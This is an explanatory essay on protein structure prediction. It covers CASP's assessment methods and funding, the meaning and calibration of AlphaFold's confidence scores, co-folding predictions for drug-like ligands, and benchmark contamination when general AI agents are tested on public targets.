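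The score can also be low for a mostly accurate model. If a protein has two equal halves joined by a hinge, a model that gets each half exactly right but bends the hinge too far scores about 50, because when the program overlays one half, the other is out of place. Assessors therefore divide many proteins into evaluation units, parts whose shape they can judge separately. Large units still tend to score lower, mainly because small errors in angle move distant parts of the chain further from their true positions (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment*, 2025).

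### From doubtful methods to a ceiling

In the early rounds, assessors mostly wanted to know whether the methods were of any use. Predictors did not get the overall fold of most proteins right until 2018. Two years later, at CASP14, DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2. Its predictions for more than 100 proteins were within about an atom's width of the experimental structure in two-thirds of cases and highly accurate in most of the rest, according to figures CASP's director, John Moult, gave Fortune (2020). The best models submitted by any group for each unit had a median GDT_TS above 90 that year.

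Other groups then adopted AlphaFold 2. *Tertiary structure assessment at CASP15* (2023) reports that most of the best scorers in 2022 used it in some way and that no group stood out. DeepMind did not take part in CASP16 in 2024, but AlphaFold 3 had just become available through a web server, and an outside researcher entered its predictions. In that round, 110 groups from 22 countries submitted more than 128,000 predictions for 101 targets.

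Accuracy on single proteins rose slightly from 2020 to 2022 and hardly at all from 2022 to 2024, although there were fewer poor models. CASP's organisers, Kryshtafovych and colleagues, believe that most predictions now agree with experiment about as closely as experimental error allows. The levelling-off alone is weak evidence of this, because most groups built on AlphaFold and might have reached its limits together. But in three cases, comparing the prediction with experiment led an assessor to suggest improvements to the experimental structure. Yuan and colleagues also found that predictions agreed less well with experimental structures that had poor MolProbity scores. Some of those structures may contain errors, but proteins whose structures are hard to determine may also be hard to predict.

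For one CASP16 target, a turkey virus protein, most groups modelled part of the structure as a helix, whereas the experiment showed a flexible loop. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the protein also adopts the helical shape, but only further experiments could settle this. As predictions improve, assessors will see more cases in which a prediction disagrees with the experiment but may not be wrong.

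Yuan and colleagues report that no evaluation unit in CASP16 had its fold predicted incorrectly. This result covers 74 units in the main phase, and even if they were a random sample of proteins, 74 successes in a row would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 4%. In the hardest cases, the result also refers to the best model that anyone submitted, while a biologist usually has one model from one program. Some predictions still contained errors. Experimenters had cut one viral protein short to study it, which apparently caused the end of the chain to fold back on itself, but most groups predicted the extended helix expected in the full-length protein. In another target, most groups misplaced a loop whose shape seems to depend on the partner it binds.

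Progress on complexes came later and is less complete. In 2020 predictors produced at least one successful model for 31% of complexes. In 2022, after DeepMind had released a version of AlphaFold trained on complexes, they did so for 90%. A model counted as successful if it scored above 0.5 out of 1 on each of four measures. That threshold is fairly low, and only one group had to reach it for each complex. Zhang and colleagues found that even the leading groups at CASP16 could predict only slightly more than half of the 40 complexes to high accuracy, which is closer to what a user of a single method would experience. Models were also scored on contacts between chains, by combining the share of real contacts that a model included with the share of its contacts that were real. The best models averaged about 0.8, which was higher than in 2022, but the targets may have been slightly easier.

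Antibodies were among the hardest targets. Proteins that have worked together for millions of years tend to have matching mutations where they touch, and AlphaFold can use these to work out how they fit. An antibody and the molecule it attacks have not evolved together in this way. Eight CASP16 targets were of this kind, and one group, kozakovvajda, succeeded on more than 60% of them. It searched for possible arrangements with a traditional docking program, which tries to fit two shapes together, and used AlphaFold in a supporting role. Zhang and colleagues decline to call this a breakthrough because there were so few targets. Five successes out of eight would be consistent with a true success rate between about 25% and 90%.

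CASP16 had 42 RNA targets. Predictions were mostly poor unless the groups could start from a known related structure, and the best deep-learning methods did no better than traditional ones. Groups generally placed the standard base pairs, which form double helices, correctly, but missed many of the unusual pairs that hold the rest of the molecule in shape. In one target they missed all six unusual pairs. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the main cause is that the PDB contains far fewer RNA structures than protein structures, so the methods have less to learn from.

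### Testing where AlphaFold fails

For CASP17, the organisers concentrated on problems that deep learning had not solved. They asked for antibodies and other immune complexes, proteins bound to drug-like molecules, RNA and DNA, and molecules that switch between several shapes. They still included single proteins but wanted difficult ones, such as very large proteins, proteins embedded in cell membranes, and proteins with few known relatives. Their call for targets requested structures that AlphaFold 3 models poorly and gave the rule of thumb that a structure it can model well is probably not challenging enough for CASP.

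The organisers planned to post the assessed results the day before the conference opened in Rome on 30 November 2026. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported one team's results that day in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026). A joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins, stoichiometry and immune complexes. Its system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs side by side and selects among their models. The report relies on information from the supercomputer centre and gives rankings but no accuracy scores. A team can come first on immune complexes and still get most of them wrong, so we cannot tell from the rankings whether anyone has overcome the difficulty seen in 2024.

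There is a good case for the organisers' choice of difficult targets. Targets and assessors' time are both scarce, and a target that nearly every group predicts almost perfectly provides little evidence about which method is better. A difficult target can reveal a promising approach, as the antibodies did in 2024, and developers will work on whatever CASP tests.

However, a CASP score was never quite an estimate of accuracy on ordinary proteins, and this rule makes it even less of one. If a new version of a popular program did slightly worse on easy proteins, CASP might not detect the decline. Researchers can still compare predictions with structures that the PDB releases after a program's training, but the developers usually choose which proteins to include and which results to publish. CASP prevents this by using deadlines and outside assessors.

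The rule also makes comparisons with AlphaFold 3 harder to interpret. Suppose AlphaFold 3 and a rival each fail on one protein in ten, and their failures are unrelated. If experimenters donate only proteins on which AlphaFold 3 fails, AlphaFold 3 will score zero while the equally good rival succeeds on 90% of them. In practice, many rivals contain AlphaFold and share its failures, and donors will not apply the rule strictly, so the effect should be much smaller. The rule still favours methods that differ from AlphaFold, whether or not they are better overall.

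Another problem arises if donors judge AlphaFold 3's success by its own confidence score. Donors who have already solved a structure can compare it with the prediction, but those still working on it may have only the score, and would then tend to hold back proteins for which AlphaFold's confidence is high. Some of those predictions may be wrong, and users are least likely to catch errors in high-confidence predictions. CASP would benefit from receiving a few such targets chosen without regard to AlphaFold's performance.

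The organisers made a similar decision about the programs that some groups enter to estimate how accurate other groups' models are. In CASP17 these programs no longer had to assess models of single proteins, although they still assessed the contacts in complexes. The organisers said they made this change because the accuracy estimates that model builders supply with their own structures have proved consistently reliable.

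If a model builder's own score is dependable, a second assessment adds little, and the effort is better spent on complexes, where choosing the best model is still difficult. At CASP16, even the best group at this task ranked its best model first for only about 60% of complexes. Yuan and colleagues call ranking a persistent weakness for single proteins as well. A score can be dependable and still rank models poorly, because it may correctly show which parts of a structure are doubtful but be unable to separate five models that are almost equally good.

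An outside estimate is most valuable when the builder's own score is wrong, and a new system's score may be less reliable than those of earlier systems. The organisers still collect experimental structures for difficult single proteins, so anyone can check the builders' scores against them. CASP now provides fewer chances to do this for easy proteins, and developers of independent estimators have less reason to keep their programs up to date.

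### Donated targets and short-term money

CASP obtained about 1,300 targets over its first sixteen rounds, all from laboratories that had their own reasons for solving the structures. The 2024 targets came from 56 groups in 15 countries. The organisers can ask for particular kinds of molecule but depend on what laboratories offer. For example, Kryshtafovych and colleagues found membrane proteins no harder to predict than others, but they had only 15 membrane evaluation units from three rounds. In 2024, pharmaceutical companies provided four sets of drug-like molecules, all involving well-known drug targets, some of whose complexes were already in the PDB. AlphaFold 3, which the assessors ran for comparison, comfortably beat every participating group on this relatively easy set. The organisers admit that their narrower focus in 2026 made good targets harder to find.

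CASP's funding has been less dependable than its supply of targets. *CASP17?* (boboviz, 2025), a post on the message board of the volunteer computing project Rosetta@home, quotes a July 2025 report in *Science* that CASP's grant from the US National Institutes of Health had run out. The organisers had applied the year before to renew the $800,000 grant, but the agency had not reassured them about its future. Emergency support from the University of California, Davis, was due to end on 8 August, and the university had told the two researchers who ran the programme that their jobs would end within weeks.

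Later that month Moult told the health news site STAT that Google DeepMind would make a one-time gift to support CASP for about 12 months. He did not disclose the amount. The gift would have funded the organisers roughly to the end of the 2026 prediction season, but CASP is held every two years and needs funding for longer than that.

The gift also meant that a company was paying for a test of its own technology. John Jumper of DeepMind sits on CASP's scientific advisory board, alongside academics who build competing methods. The rules on assessors, the secrecy of the targets and the publication of all the predictions limit how far a sponsor could influence a result. A sponsor might have more influence over whether another round takes place. After the AlphaFold team broke up, Moult told Scientific American that DeepMind had chosen protein folding as a problem on which it could show "in a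 clean way" whether it had succeeded. In his view, it succeeded and then looked for its next mission. A company that has already shown its success has less need of the test, but biologists who use its predictions need it as much as before.

### Why last round's targets make poor tests

CASP publishes the sequences, answers and predictions for its old targets. Developers reuse these targets, which is much cheaper than finding new ones, but public answers can leak into a model's training data. Tests of general-purpose AI models on protein folding in December 2026 faced this problem.

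*Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng et al., 2026) tested 12 coding agents from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on CASP16 targets. These agents are general-purpose models that write and run programs. They had to predict the position of every atom within a fixed time and without specialised neural networks such as AlphaFold. The best agent, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, reached a mean GDT_TS of 56.9 with access to databases of sequences and known structures. Without the databases it reached 24.1, a score at which a predicted structure usually has the wrong fold. On targets with a closely related known structure, agents with database access scored close to AlphaFold 3. Where a search found no related structure, they scored less than half as high.

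This is a remarkable result for systems not built to fold proteins. However, the CASP16 structures had been public for a year or more, so the models' training data may have included some of them, or papers describing them. The low score without databases suggests that the agents could not simply reproduce the answers. They may still have learned useful information in training, such as a protein's family or what its relatives look like, and used it to search the databases more effectively.

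The doubt is greater for older targets. Ouyang's *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning* describes another benchmark, in which general-purpose models beat the best automated methods from the early CASPs under the same conditions. The original competitors had never seen those structures, but the answers had been public for decades when the AI models were trained. Ouyang had earlier tested one of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5.1, with stricter controls, including checking its reasoning for signs of memorisation. He concluded that such models rely on recall.

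*Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale* (Tu, 2026) found that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 could predict the next amino acid in little-studied bacterial proteins, but not when the amino acids were shuffled. To check whether the models had merely memorised these sequences, Tu and a colleague collected 56 proteins that first became public in August 2026, after the models' training data ended, and that shared less than 50% of their sequence with any earlier protein. The models could still predict these sequences, so they had evidently learned patterns that carry over to new proteins. More distant relatives could have helped, though, since proteins that share much less than half their sequence often have the same fold. The study tested only sequence prediction. Testing whether the models can predict the shapes of new proteins would require proteins whose structures have not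 been published. CASP uses such proteins, and anyone can register for it.

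## What AlphaFold's confidence scores tell a user

AlphaFold's database colours each part of a predicted structure by its confidence score, called pLDDT, from dark blue for very high to orange for very low. A biologist deciding whether to rely on a predicted drug pocket will probably look at these colours first. However, pLDDT measures confidence only in the local shape of the protein chain. Two other scores, predicted aligned error and ipTM, measure confidence in how larger parts of a chain, or separate chains, sit relative to each other. None of the three scores is the probability that a structure is right.

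### How AlphaFold produces each score

pLDDT stands for "predicted lDDT". The lDDT, or local distance difference test, measures how accurate a prediction is around one residue (an amino acid in a chain). *Emerging frontiers in protein structure prediction following the AlphaFold revolution* (2025) describes how researchers calculate it. They find the atoms within 15 Å of the residue in the experimental structure, check whether the prediction reproduces each distance to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å, and average the four success rates. AlphaFold2 uses only the central carbon atom of each residue, while AlphaFold 3 uses all atoms.

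Suppose a residue has 20 neighbours within 15 Å. If the prediction gets 12 of the distances right to within 0.5 Å, 16 to within 1 Å, 18 to within 2 Å and all 20 to within 4 Å, the rates are 60%, 80%, 90% and 100%, and the lDDT is their average, 82.5. Unlike GDT_TS, lDDT doesn't require superimposing one structure on the other. A badly bent hinge between two accurate halves barely lowers the lDDT, because most of a residue's close neighbours are in its own half.

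Computing an lDDT requires the experimental structure, which AlphaFold users usually lack. AlphaFold2's developers therefore trained an extra part of the network to estimate the score. They knew the true structures during training, so they could calculate the real lDDT of each residue. *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions* (2026) explains that the extra part learned to predict that value from the 384 numbers the network uses to represent the residue. For a new protein, it makes the same estimate without an experimental structure.

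*Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (2021) reports that pLDDT was well calibrated on 10,215 recently solved protein chains held out of training. This means that residues with a pLDDT of 90 have a true lDDT of about 90 on average, not that 90% of them are correct. The correlation between pLDDT and true lDDT was about 0.76, so pLDDT accounts for a little over half of the variation in true local accuracy, and a residue's true accuracy can be much higher or lower than its score.

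Since pLDDT is a local score, *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database*, the paper that introduced the database, recommends it for judging confidence within a single domain, a part of the chain that folds as a unit. Users need the predicted aligned error, or PAE, to judge how domains are arranged. The PAE for residues *i* and *j* is AlphaFold's estimate, in ångströms, of how far *j* would be from its true position if the predicted and true structures were aligned at *i*. A protein of 300 residues has 90,000 of these values, which users usually view as a coloured square. If AlphaFold has predicted two domains well but their arrangement is uncertain, the PAE is low within each domain and high between them. A pocket lined by residues from both domains could then have very high pLDDT throughout and still have the wrong shape.

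For complexes, AlphaFold condenses the PAE values between chains into one number, the ipTM:

ipTM = max over *i* of the average over *j* of 1 / (1 + (PAE(*i*, *j*) / d₀)²)

Here *i* is a residue in one chain, and the average runs over every residue *j* in the other chains. The distance d₀ sets the scale and increases with the number of residues, so that large complexes do not score badly just because they are large. An expected error of half d₀ contributes 0.8 to the average, an error of d₀ contributes 0.5, and an error of three times d₀ contributes 0.1. AlphaFold repeats the calculation for each *i* and keeps the highest average.

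Suppose the partner chain has 100 residues. Measured from the best reference residue, 60 have an expected error of half d₀ and the other 40 have an expected error of three times d₀. The ipTM is then 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 0.52. If those 40 residues are a floppy tail that never touches the other chain, the contact between the two proteins may be predicted well despite the mediocre score. Another researcher has proposed a variant, ipSAE, that counts only pairs of residues with a low PAE.

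### What the scores leave out

AlphaFold2 takes only protein sequences as input. These do not specify whether the protein carries a metal ion, a drug or a chemical modification, or how acidic its surroundings are, although each can change the protein's shape. A high pLDDT therefore does not guarantee that a binding pocket will keep its predicted shape once a drug molecule enters it.

Leaving out a protein's partners can also make a prediction less accurate. Hryc and Baker (2022), in *AlphaFold2 and CryoEM*, compared predictions with maps from electron cryomicroscopy, which images frozen molecules with an electron microscope. In the shell of a virus called ε15, AlphaFold2 put part of one protein up to about 17 Å from its place in the published structure. Six copies of the protein meet near this point, but AlphaFold2 had modelled only one. The pLDDT there was below 70, which would have given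 a user some warning. The score was less helpful for a coronavirus protein that works in pairs. When Hryc and Baker supplied two copies of the sequence instead of one, the average error fell from 11.5 to 9.5 Å, but the mean pLDDT also fell, from 48 to 39. Both scores were low enough to show that the predictions were poor, but a user who chose between the predictions by pLDDT would have picked the less accurate one.

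Many proteins also switch between shapes as they work. AlphaFold normally gives one shape, or several similar ones, and a high score does not rule out other shapes. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that CASP16 had ten targets with several distinct shapes. The assessors counted five as partial successes, but only one of these yielded high-accuracy structures of a shape not already known. Users also cannot use pLDDT to judge how much a folded protein moves, because earlier research found no relation between the score and the local flexibility of compact proteins.

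### A test against 102 experimental maps

*AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed test of what pLDDT means in practice. It covers AlphaFold2, which produced the predictions in the AlphaFold database. Researchers usually compare a prediction with the model in the PDB, but where the two disagree, either could be wrong. Terwilliger and his team therefore compared the predictions directly with the experimental electron density.

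The team began with 215 crystal structures deposited between December 2021 and May 2022, all solved by a method that crystallographers tend to use for relatively difficult proteins. They recalculated the density maps from the deposited X-ray data, starting from AlphaFold predictions instead of the deposited models, and kept the 102 cases with a free R value of 0.30 or lower. Any bias this left in the maps should have favoured AlphaFold.

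The team then measured how well each prediction matched its map, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The predictions averaged 0.56 and the deposited models 0.86. Part of the gap came from predictions that were slightly bent or had a domain in the wrong place. When the team smoothly warped each prediction towards the deposited model, the average rose to 0.67, which still left most of the gap.

This comparison puts AlphaFold at a slight disadvantage, since crystallographers had fitted the deposited models to the same X-ray data. A fairer benchmark is the difference between two experimental structures of the same protein. The team found 926 pairs of high-resolution structures in which the same protein had crystallised in two different arrangements, so that neighbouring molecules pressed on it in different places. The backbones in these pairs typically differed by 0.6 Å, while AlphaFold's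 predictions typically differed from the deposited models by 1.0 Å.

A drug molecule mostly touches a protein's side chains, the parts that distinguish one amino acid from another. To judge these separately from the backbone, the team grafted each predicted side chain onto the deposited backbone. Among residues with a pLDDT of at least 70, 20% of side chains had a clearly different position from the deposited model, including 7% that were clearly incompatible with the density map. In the pairs of crystals, the corresponding figures were 6% and 2%. AlphaFold did no better on the 733 residues that the original papers had singled out for discussion, of which 53, again 7%, had side chains incompatible with the map.

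The team also measured how far the central carbon atom of each residue was from its position in the deposited model:

| pLDDT | Median error | Residues off by more than 2 Å |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| *Two crystals of the same protein* | *0.3 Å* | *5%* |

On these figures, if a protein has 300 residues, all with a pLDDT above 90, half of them would be within about 0.6 Å of their experimental positions, which is close enough for most purposes. About 30 would be off by more than 2 Å. If someone crystallised the protein a second time, about 15 would differ by that much from the first experimental structure. The 30 errors would probably be clustered along the chain, because a misplaced loop or domain puts several residues out of position together. Many proteins would have few such errors, and some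 would have far more than 30.

Side chains add another risk, because even a low error rate per residue can leave considerable doubt about a pocket. If ten side chains line the biologist's pocket and each has a 7% chance of being clearly wrong, the chance that at least one is clearly wrong is 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52%. This assumes the errors are independent, which they may not be.

The 10% figure is compatible with pLDDT being well calibrated. The developers calibrated the score against lDDT, which compares distances within 15 Å, whereas the table gives errors after the team had overlaid whole chains. A slightly bent prediction can be accurate in the neighbourhood of every residue and still put one end of the protein several ångströms out of place, so a user would be wrong to read "very high confidence" as a statement about absolute positions. Terwilliger and colleagues note that their side-chain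 results are broadly consistent with the developers' own estimates.

The sample was also easier to predict than the database as a whole. About 86% of its residues had a pLDDT above 90, compared with 36% in human proteins, where 42% are below 70. Only about 4% of the sample's residues scored below 80, so the bottom rows of the table are less certain than the top one. In a larger set of recent structures, the developers had found a typical backbone difference of 2.3 Å, more than twice the 1.0 Å found here.

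### Good regions with low scores and bad regions with high ones

A common rule of thumb is to trust regions with a pLDDT of 70 or more and ignore the rest. Newer studies have found exceptions both above and below that cutoff.

In *Categorizing prediction modes within low-pLDDT regions of AlphaFold2 structures*, Williams, Chen and colleagues (2025) surveyed the low-scoring regions of human proteins. In many, the chain runs in wide, empty loops with impossible bond angles, which the team calls "barbed wire" and doesn't count as a prediction. Other low-scoring regions look like normal folded protein, and some are nearly correct. The best examples are parts of two proteins in eIF3, a large complex that helps cells start making proteins. Both closely match an experimental structure with a resolution of 3.0 Å, but AlphaFold2 gave one a low score and the other a very low one, so a user who discarded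 everything below 70 would have lost both.

It is hard to say how common such cases are. Williams and colleagues found very few experimental structures of other regions like these, because proteins that behave well in the laboratory are mostly the ones AlphaFold2 predicts with high confidence. Users therefore have little evidence about the regions where they most need to know whether the score is too cautious. Some evidence suggests that AlphaFold 3 gives these regions higher scores, but the team could not study this systematically because nobody has published AlphaFold 3 predictions for all of an organism's proteins.

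A high confidence score on a wrong structure is more dangerous than a low score on a correct one, because the user has less reason to check. *Fold or flop* (Sarti and Cazals, 2026) surveys AlphaFold2's predictions for human proteins. The structures it mainly identifies as suspect are helices 100 to 300 residues long, often with sharp bends, that stick out into empty space. Many of them have a pLDDT above 70. Sarti and Cazals built a second score that counts each residue's neighbours and compares the pattern with examples of plausible and implausible structure. In 3,711 of 23,393 predictions (15.8%), at least a tenth of the residues had a high pLDDT but a low score on this second measure. In 480 predictions, at least half of the residues did.

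These figures measure disagreement between two scores, so they are not an error rate. Sarti and Cazals could not calculate an ordinary accuracy figure for their score because they had labelled some of their training examples with imperfect rules. They did find some experimental support in 273 proteins that had no known structure but in which experimenters had found disordered regions, stretches with no stable shape. In some groups of these proteins, AlphaFold2 had given a definite structure, usually a long helix, to as many as 80% of the disordered residues. Some of these helices may be real but form only when the protein binds a partner, as Williams and colleagues found for many exposed, high-scoring helices.

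PROCHECK, which crystallographers use to check backbone angles, did not flag these helices, because every residue in a long helix can have normal angles even if the helix as a whole is implausible. It mostly flagged the barbed-wire regions, which already had low confidence scores.

### Why an ipTM of 0.8 is not an 80% chance

Like pLDDT, ipTM estimates a degree of similarity, in this case between the predicted and true arrangements of the chains. Users can easily mistake an ipTM of 0.8 for an 80% chance that the complex is right, because the score runs from 0 to 1 and many researchers use it as a cut-off. *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality* (Sagadinov, Viliuga and Elofsson, 2026) measured how misleading this interpretation is.

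They first had to define "right", and they used DockQ, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely a predicted interface matches the experimental one. By convention, a score of at least 0.23 is acceptable, 0.49 is medium quality and 0.80 is high quality. Out of 100 complexes with an ipTM near 0.8, more will meet the acceptable standard than the high one, so 0.8 cannot be the success rate for both.

They then used isotonic regression to convert ipTM into a separate probability for each standard. This method finds the success rates that best fit past predictions with known outcomes, on the condition that the rate never falls as the score rises. Suppose five predictions have scores of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and turn out wrong, right, wrong, right and right. The success at 0.6 and the failure at 0.7 are in the wrong order, so the method pools them and gives both a success rate of 50%. It gives 0%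 to the prediction at 0.5 and 100% to the top two. With thousands of predictions, the rates can rise in much smaller steps. Because the rate never falls as the score rises, the predictions keep their ranking, apart from ties.

Sagadinov and colleagues did this for two collections. One consisted of AlphaFold 3 predictions of antibodies bound to their targets. They fitted the conversion on 7,045 older complexes and tested it on 1,257 newer ones. The other consisted of 1,922 general protein complexes, predicted by an earlier version of AlphaFold. For each collection they calculated the calibration error, which is the average gap between the stated probability and the actual success rate. The table gives it in percentage points:

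| Standard | Antibodies, raw ipTM | Antibodies, calibrated | General complexes, raw ipTM | General complexes, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 14.6 | 2.8 | 7.7 | 2.0 |
| Medium | 19.1 | 1.4 | 19.6 | 0.9 |
| High | 33.4 | 1.3 | 44.3 | 1.2 |

The raw ipTM score was already good at telling high-quality complexes from the others. In a randomly chosen pair of general complexes, one from each group, the high-quality one had the higher score about 88% of the time. But far fewer than four out of five complexes with an ipTM of 0.8 were of high quality, so a laboratory could not read the score as the probability that a complex was of high quality.

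The conversion worked much less well on new kinds of data. When Sagadinov and colleagues applied the conversion fitted on general complexes to 304 complexes from the AlphaFold database, its calibration error at the medium standard was 16.3 points, compared with 9.2 for raw ipTM. It was also slightly worse than raw ipTM at the acceptable standard, but better at the high standard, with an error of 8.1 points compared with 30.9. This may be because the researchers who assembled the general collection had removed complexes that resembled AlphaFold's training data. Removing them would tend to lower the success rate at a given score, so a conversion fitted on that collection would underestimate the success rate in a collection with more complexes like those in the training data.

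The remedy was to refit the conversion using a few complexes from the new collection. At the high standard, samples of as few as five complexes, the smallest size tested, gave a clear improvement over raw ipTM. At the other two standards, it took about 30 complexes to reduce the calibration error below that of raw ipTM.

Thirty experimental structures could take a laboratory studying an unusual family of proteins years to produce, though the number is modest for a whole field. A sample of 30 also gives only a rough estimate of the success rate. If 24 of 30 complexes turn out right, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to a little over 90%. The 30 must also resemble the predictions people will use the score for, and complexes that are easy to crystallise may not.

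### AlphaFold's own estimates against outside ones

A user who doubts AlphaFold's confidence scores could use a separate program that estimates the accuracy of finished structures. CASP16 tested whether this helps. For each target, a group called MassiveFold used AlphaFold to generate about 8,040 models, and other groups tried to pick the best ones without seeing the experimental structure. The assessors measured the accuracy lost with each choice as the lDDT of the best available model minus the lDDT of the chosen one, on a scale from 0 to 1.

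On the 24 single-protein targets where the models differed enough for the choice to matter, users who took the model with the highest AlphaFold2 self-estimate (pLDDT) would typically have lost about 0.02, compared with about 0.05 for the best independent methods. Kryshtafovych and colleagues say that earlier rounds gave the same result. A likely explanation is that pLDDT draws on the network's internal representation of the protein, while an outside program uses only the finished coordinates.

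Estimates for complexes were weaker. The simplest good method compared every model with all the others and chose the one most similar to the rest. Its choice typically scored about 0.1 below the best available model on a similar scale for interfaces, and the best participating program did slightly worse. The consensus method needs hundreds of models, so it is impractical for most users.

The task in this test was to choose among models of the same protein, all generated by AlphaFold. The results show that pLDDT is good at identifying the best of these models, but they are little evidence of whether even the best one is good enough to use.

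### New drug-like molecules

*Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a model that can predict the structure of a protein together with a small molecule bound to it, called a ligand. Other groups have built similar programs, known as co-folding models, including Boltz-1, Boltz-2, Chai-1 and Protenix. A biologist could use one to predict how a candidate drug would bind in a protein's pocket before anyone makes the drug.

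In *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) tested four co-folding models on 2,600 protein–ligand structures released after the models' training data ended. For each structure, they looked for the most similar one in the training data, counting it as similar only if it had a similar ligand in a similar position in a similar pocket. They counted a prediction as successful if the ligand was within 2 Å of its true position and most of its contacts with the protein were correct.

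All four models did well on ligands that resembled the training data and progressively worse on less similar ones. The errors were mostly in the ligand, since about nine in ten predictions had the residues around the pocket in roughly the right places. A traditional docking program given the true shape of the pocket did about equally well on familiar and unfamiliar ligands, so the unfamiliar cases were not physically harder. More training data did not obviously help, as Boltz-2 was trained on over 25,000 more PDB entries than Boltz-1 but was no better at generalising.

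Common tests hide this weakness because most of their cases resemble known structures. In PoseBusters, a widely used set of test cases, 87% of the complexes were more than 50% similar to something in the training data. At CASP16, only one of the 229 ligand targets had no similar structure in the PDB, according to *Assessment of Pharmaceutical Protein–Ligand Pose and Affinity Predictions in CASP16* (Gilson, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2025).

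A drop in accuracy would matter less if confidence dropped with it. Škrinjar and colleagues tested this by finding the ipTM cut-off that best separated right predictions from wrong ones for each model. The cut-offs ranged from 0.75 for Chai-1 to 0.99 for Protenix, with AlphaFold 3 at 0.92, so the same ipTM means different things in different programs. They then took equal numbers of right and wrong predictions at each level of similarity and counted how many the cut-off sorted correctly. It sorted 70 to 90% correctly for Boltz-1 and less than 75% for the other three models, where guessing would give 50%. The cut-offs worked about as well for unfamiliar ligands as for familiar ones.

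Lower confidence on unfamiliar ligands is not enough to keep a cut-off reliable. Suppose a cut-off accepts 70% of right predictions and 30% of wrong ones, whatever the ligand. Among 100 predictions for familiar ligands, of which 90 might be right, it would accept 66, and 63 of those (95%) would be right. Among 100 predictions for unfamiliar ligands, of which perhaps 20 are right, it would accept 38, and only 14 of those (37%) would be right. Confidence falls in this example, since the share of predictions that pass drops from 66% to 38%, but accuracy falls much more, from 90% to 20%. A user who learned to trust the cut-off on familiar ligands would be wrong most of the time on unfamiliar ones.

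Co-folding models can place new molecules accurately when the protein's binding pocket is familiar. Kim, Correy and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, tested them on 489 unpublished crystal structures of ligands bound to Mac1, part of a coronavirus protein. AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 placed about 70% of the ligands within 2 Å of their true positions, compared with 40% for a docking program. Accuracy hardly depended on how closely a ligand's chemical structure resembled those in the training data. However, as many as 326 of the group's earlier Mac1 ligands were public before the models' training cutoff, so the pocket and the usual ways of binding to it were well known. Drug developers often work with pockets that are already well studied, but a biologist with a new bacterial protein would not.

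The Mac1 results also show that a prediction can place the ligand accurately but miss changes in the protein's shape. In 20 of the crystal structures, a loop of the protein had moved by about 8 Å to make room for the ligand, and AlphaFold 3 predicted this in none of them. In 19 others, part of the backbone had flipped, and AlphaFold 3 predicted the flip in four. A chemist planning the next version of a drug would want to know about both changes.

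Agreement among repeated predictions may be a better guide to ligand predictions than ipTM. Co-folding models start from random noise, so their answers can differ from run to run. *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (Broster, Popovic and colleagues, 2026) examined sets of 25 predictions for the same complex from seven models. Choosing the prediction with the highest ipTM gave a correct structure 60.4% of the time, barely better than the 58.6% for choosing at random. In about three-quarters of the sets, the choice made no difference because all 25 predictions were right or all 25 were wrong. In the mixed sets, choosing by ipTM raised the success rate only from 54.3% to 61.4%.

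Broster and colleagues instead scored each set by how closely its predictions agreed. For each predicted ligand position, they measured the distances to its three nearest counterparts in the other predictions, capping each distance at 2 Å. They divided each distance by 2 Å, averaged the results over the whole set and subtracted the average from 1. A position whose nearest counterparts were 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 Å away would contribute 0.8.

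This score separated right predictions from wrong ones better than ipTM did, with an average AUC of 0.866 against 0.757. The difference was largest at the bottom of the scale. In the tenth of sets with the lowest ipTM, 27.3% of the top predictions were right, compared with 5.8% in the tenth with the least agreement. At the other end, 92.1% were right for the highest ipTM and 96.1% for the closest agreement. Agreement was also informative for unfamiliar ligands. Where similarity to the training data was below 50%, predictions typically differed by 0.24 Å in sets that were all correct and by 1.78 Å in sets that were all wrong.

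The biologist could therefore learn something by running a co-folding model 25 times, which takes only computing time. Agreement among the answers would not verify them, because they all come from the same model, which may predict the same wrong position every time. The method also relies on how current models behave. Some ligands move between several positions in a pocket, and a better model might predict all of them. Its predictions would then agree less and receive a worse score.

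## How structural biologists use predictions now that they are routine

Many graduate students in biology now learn AlphaFold as a standard tool. John Jumper told Fortune (2025) that it is part of training to be a molecular biologist. Structural biologists still check its predictions, though a field that uses a tool this routinely could easily stop. They now do much of their experimental work with AlphaFold's help, which makes it harder to say how independent their checks are.

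### A billion predictions and a quarter of a million measurements

The PDB holds about 250,000 structures from half a century of experiments. Many are repeat studies, and *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) puts the number of unique protein structures at around 130,000. The AlphaFold Database opened in July 2021 with 365,000 predictions and passed 200 million a year later. In 2026 its maintainers extended it from single proteins to complexes.

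In May 2026, Biohub, a research institute founded by Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, released an even larger collection of 1.1 billion structures predicted by its own system, ESMFold2. That is more than 4,000 predictions for every structure in the PDB. Most of the proteins are known only from DNA that researchers extracted from soil, seawater and other environments. In *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026), Martin Steinegger, a computational biologist in Seoul, said his biggest question was how well ESMFold2 handles proteins very different from known ones. His team had found that the first ESMFold was not especially good at them.

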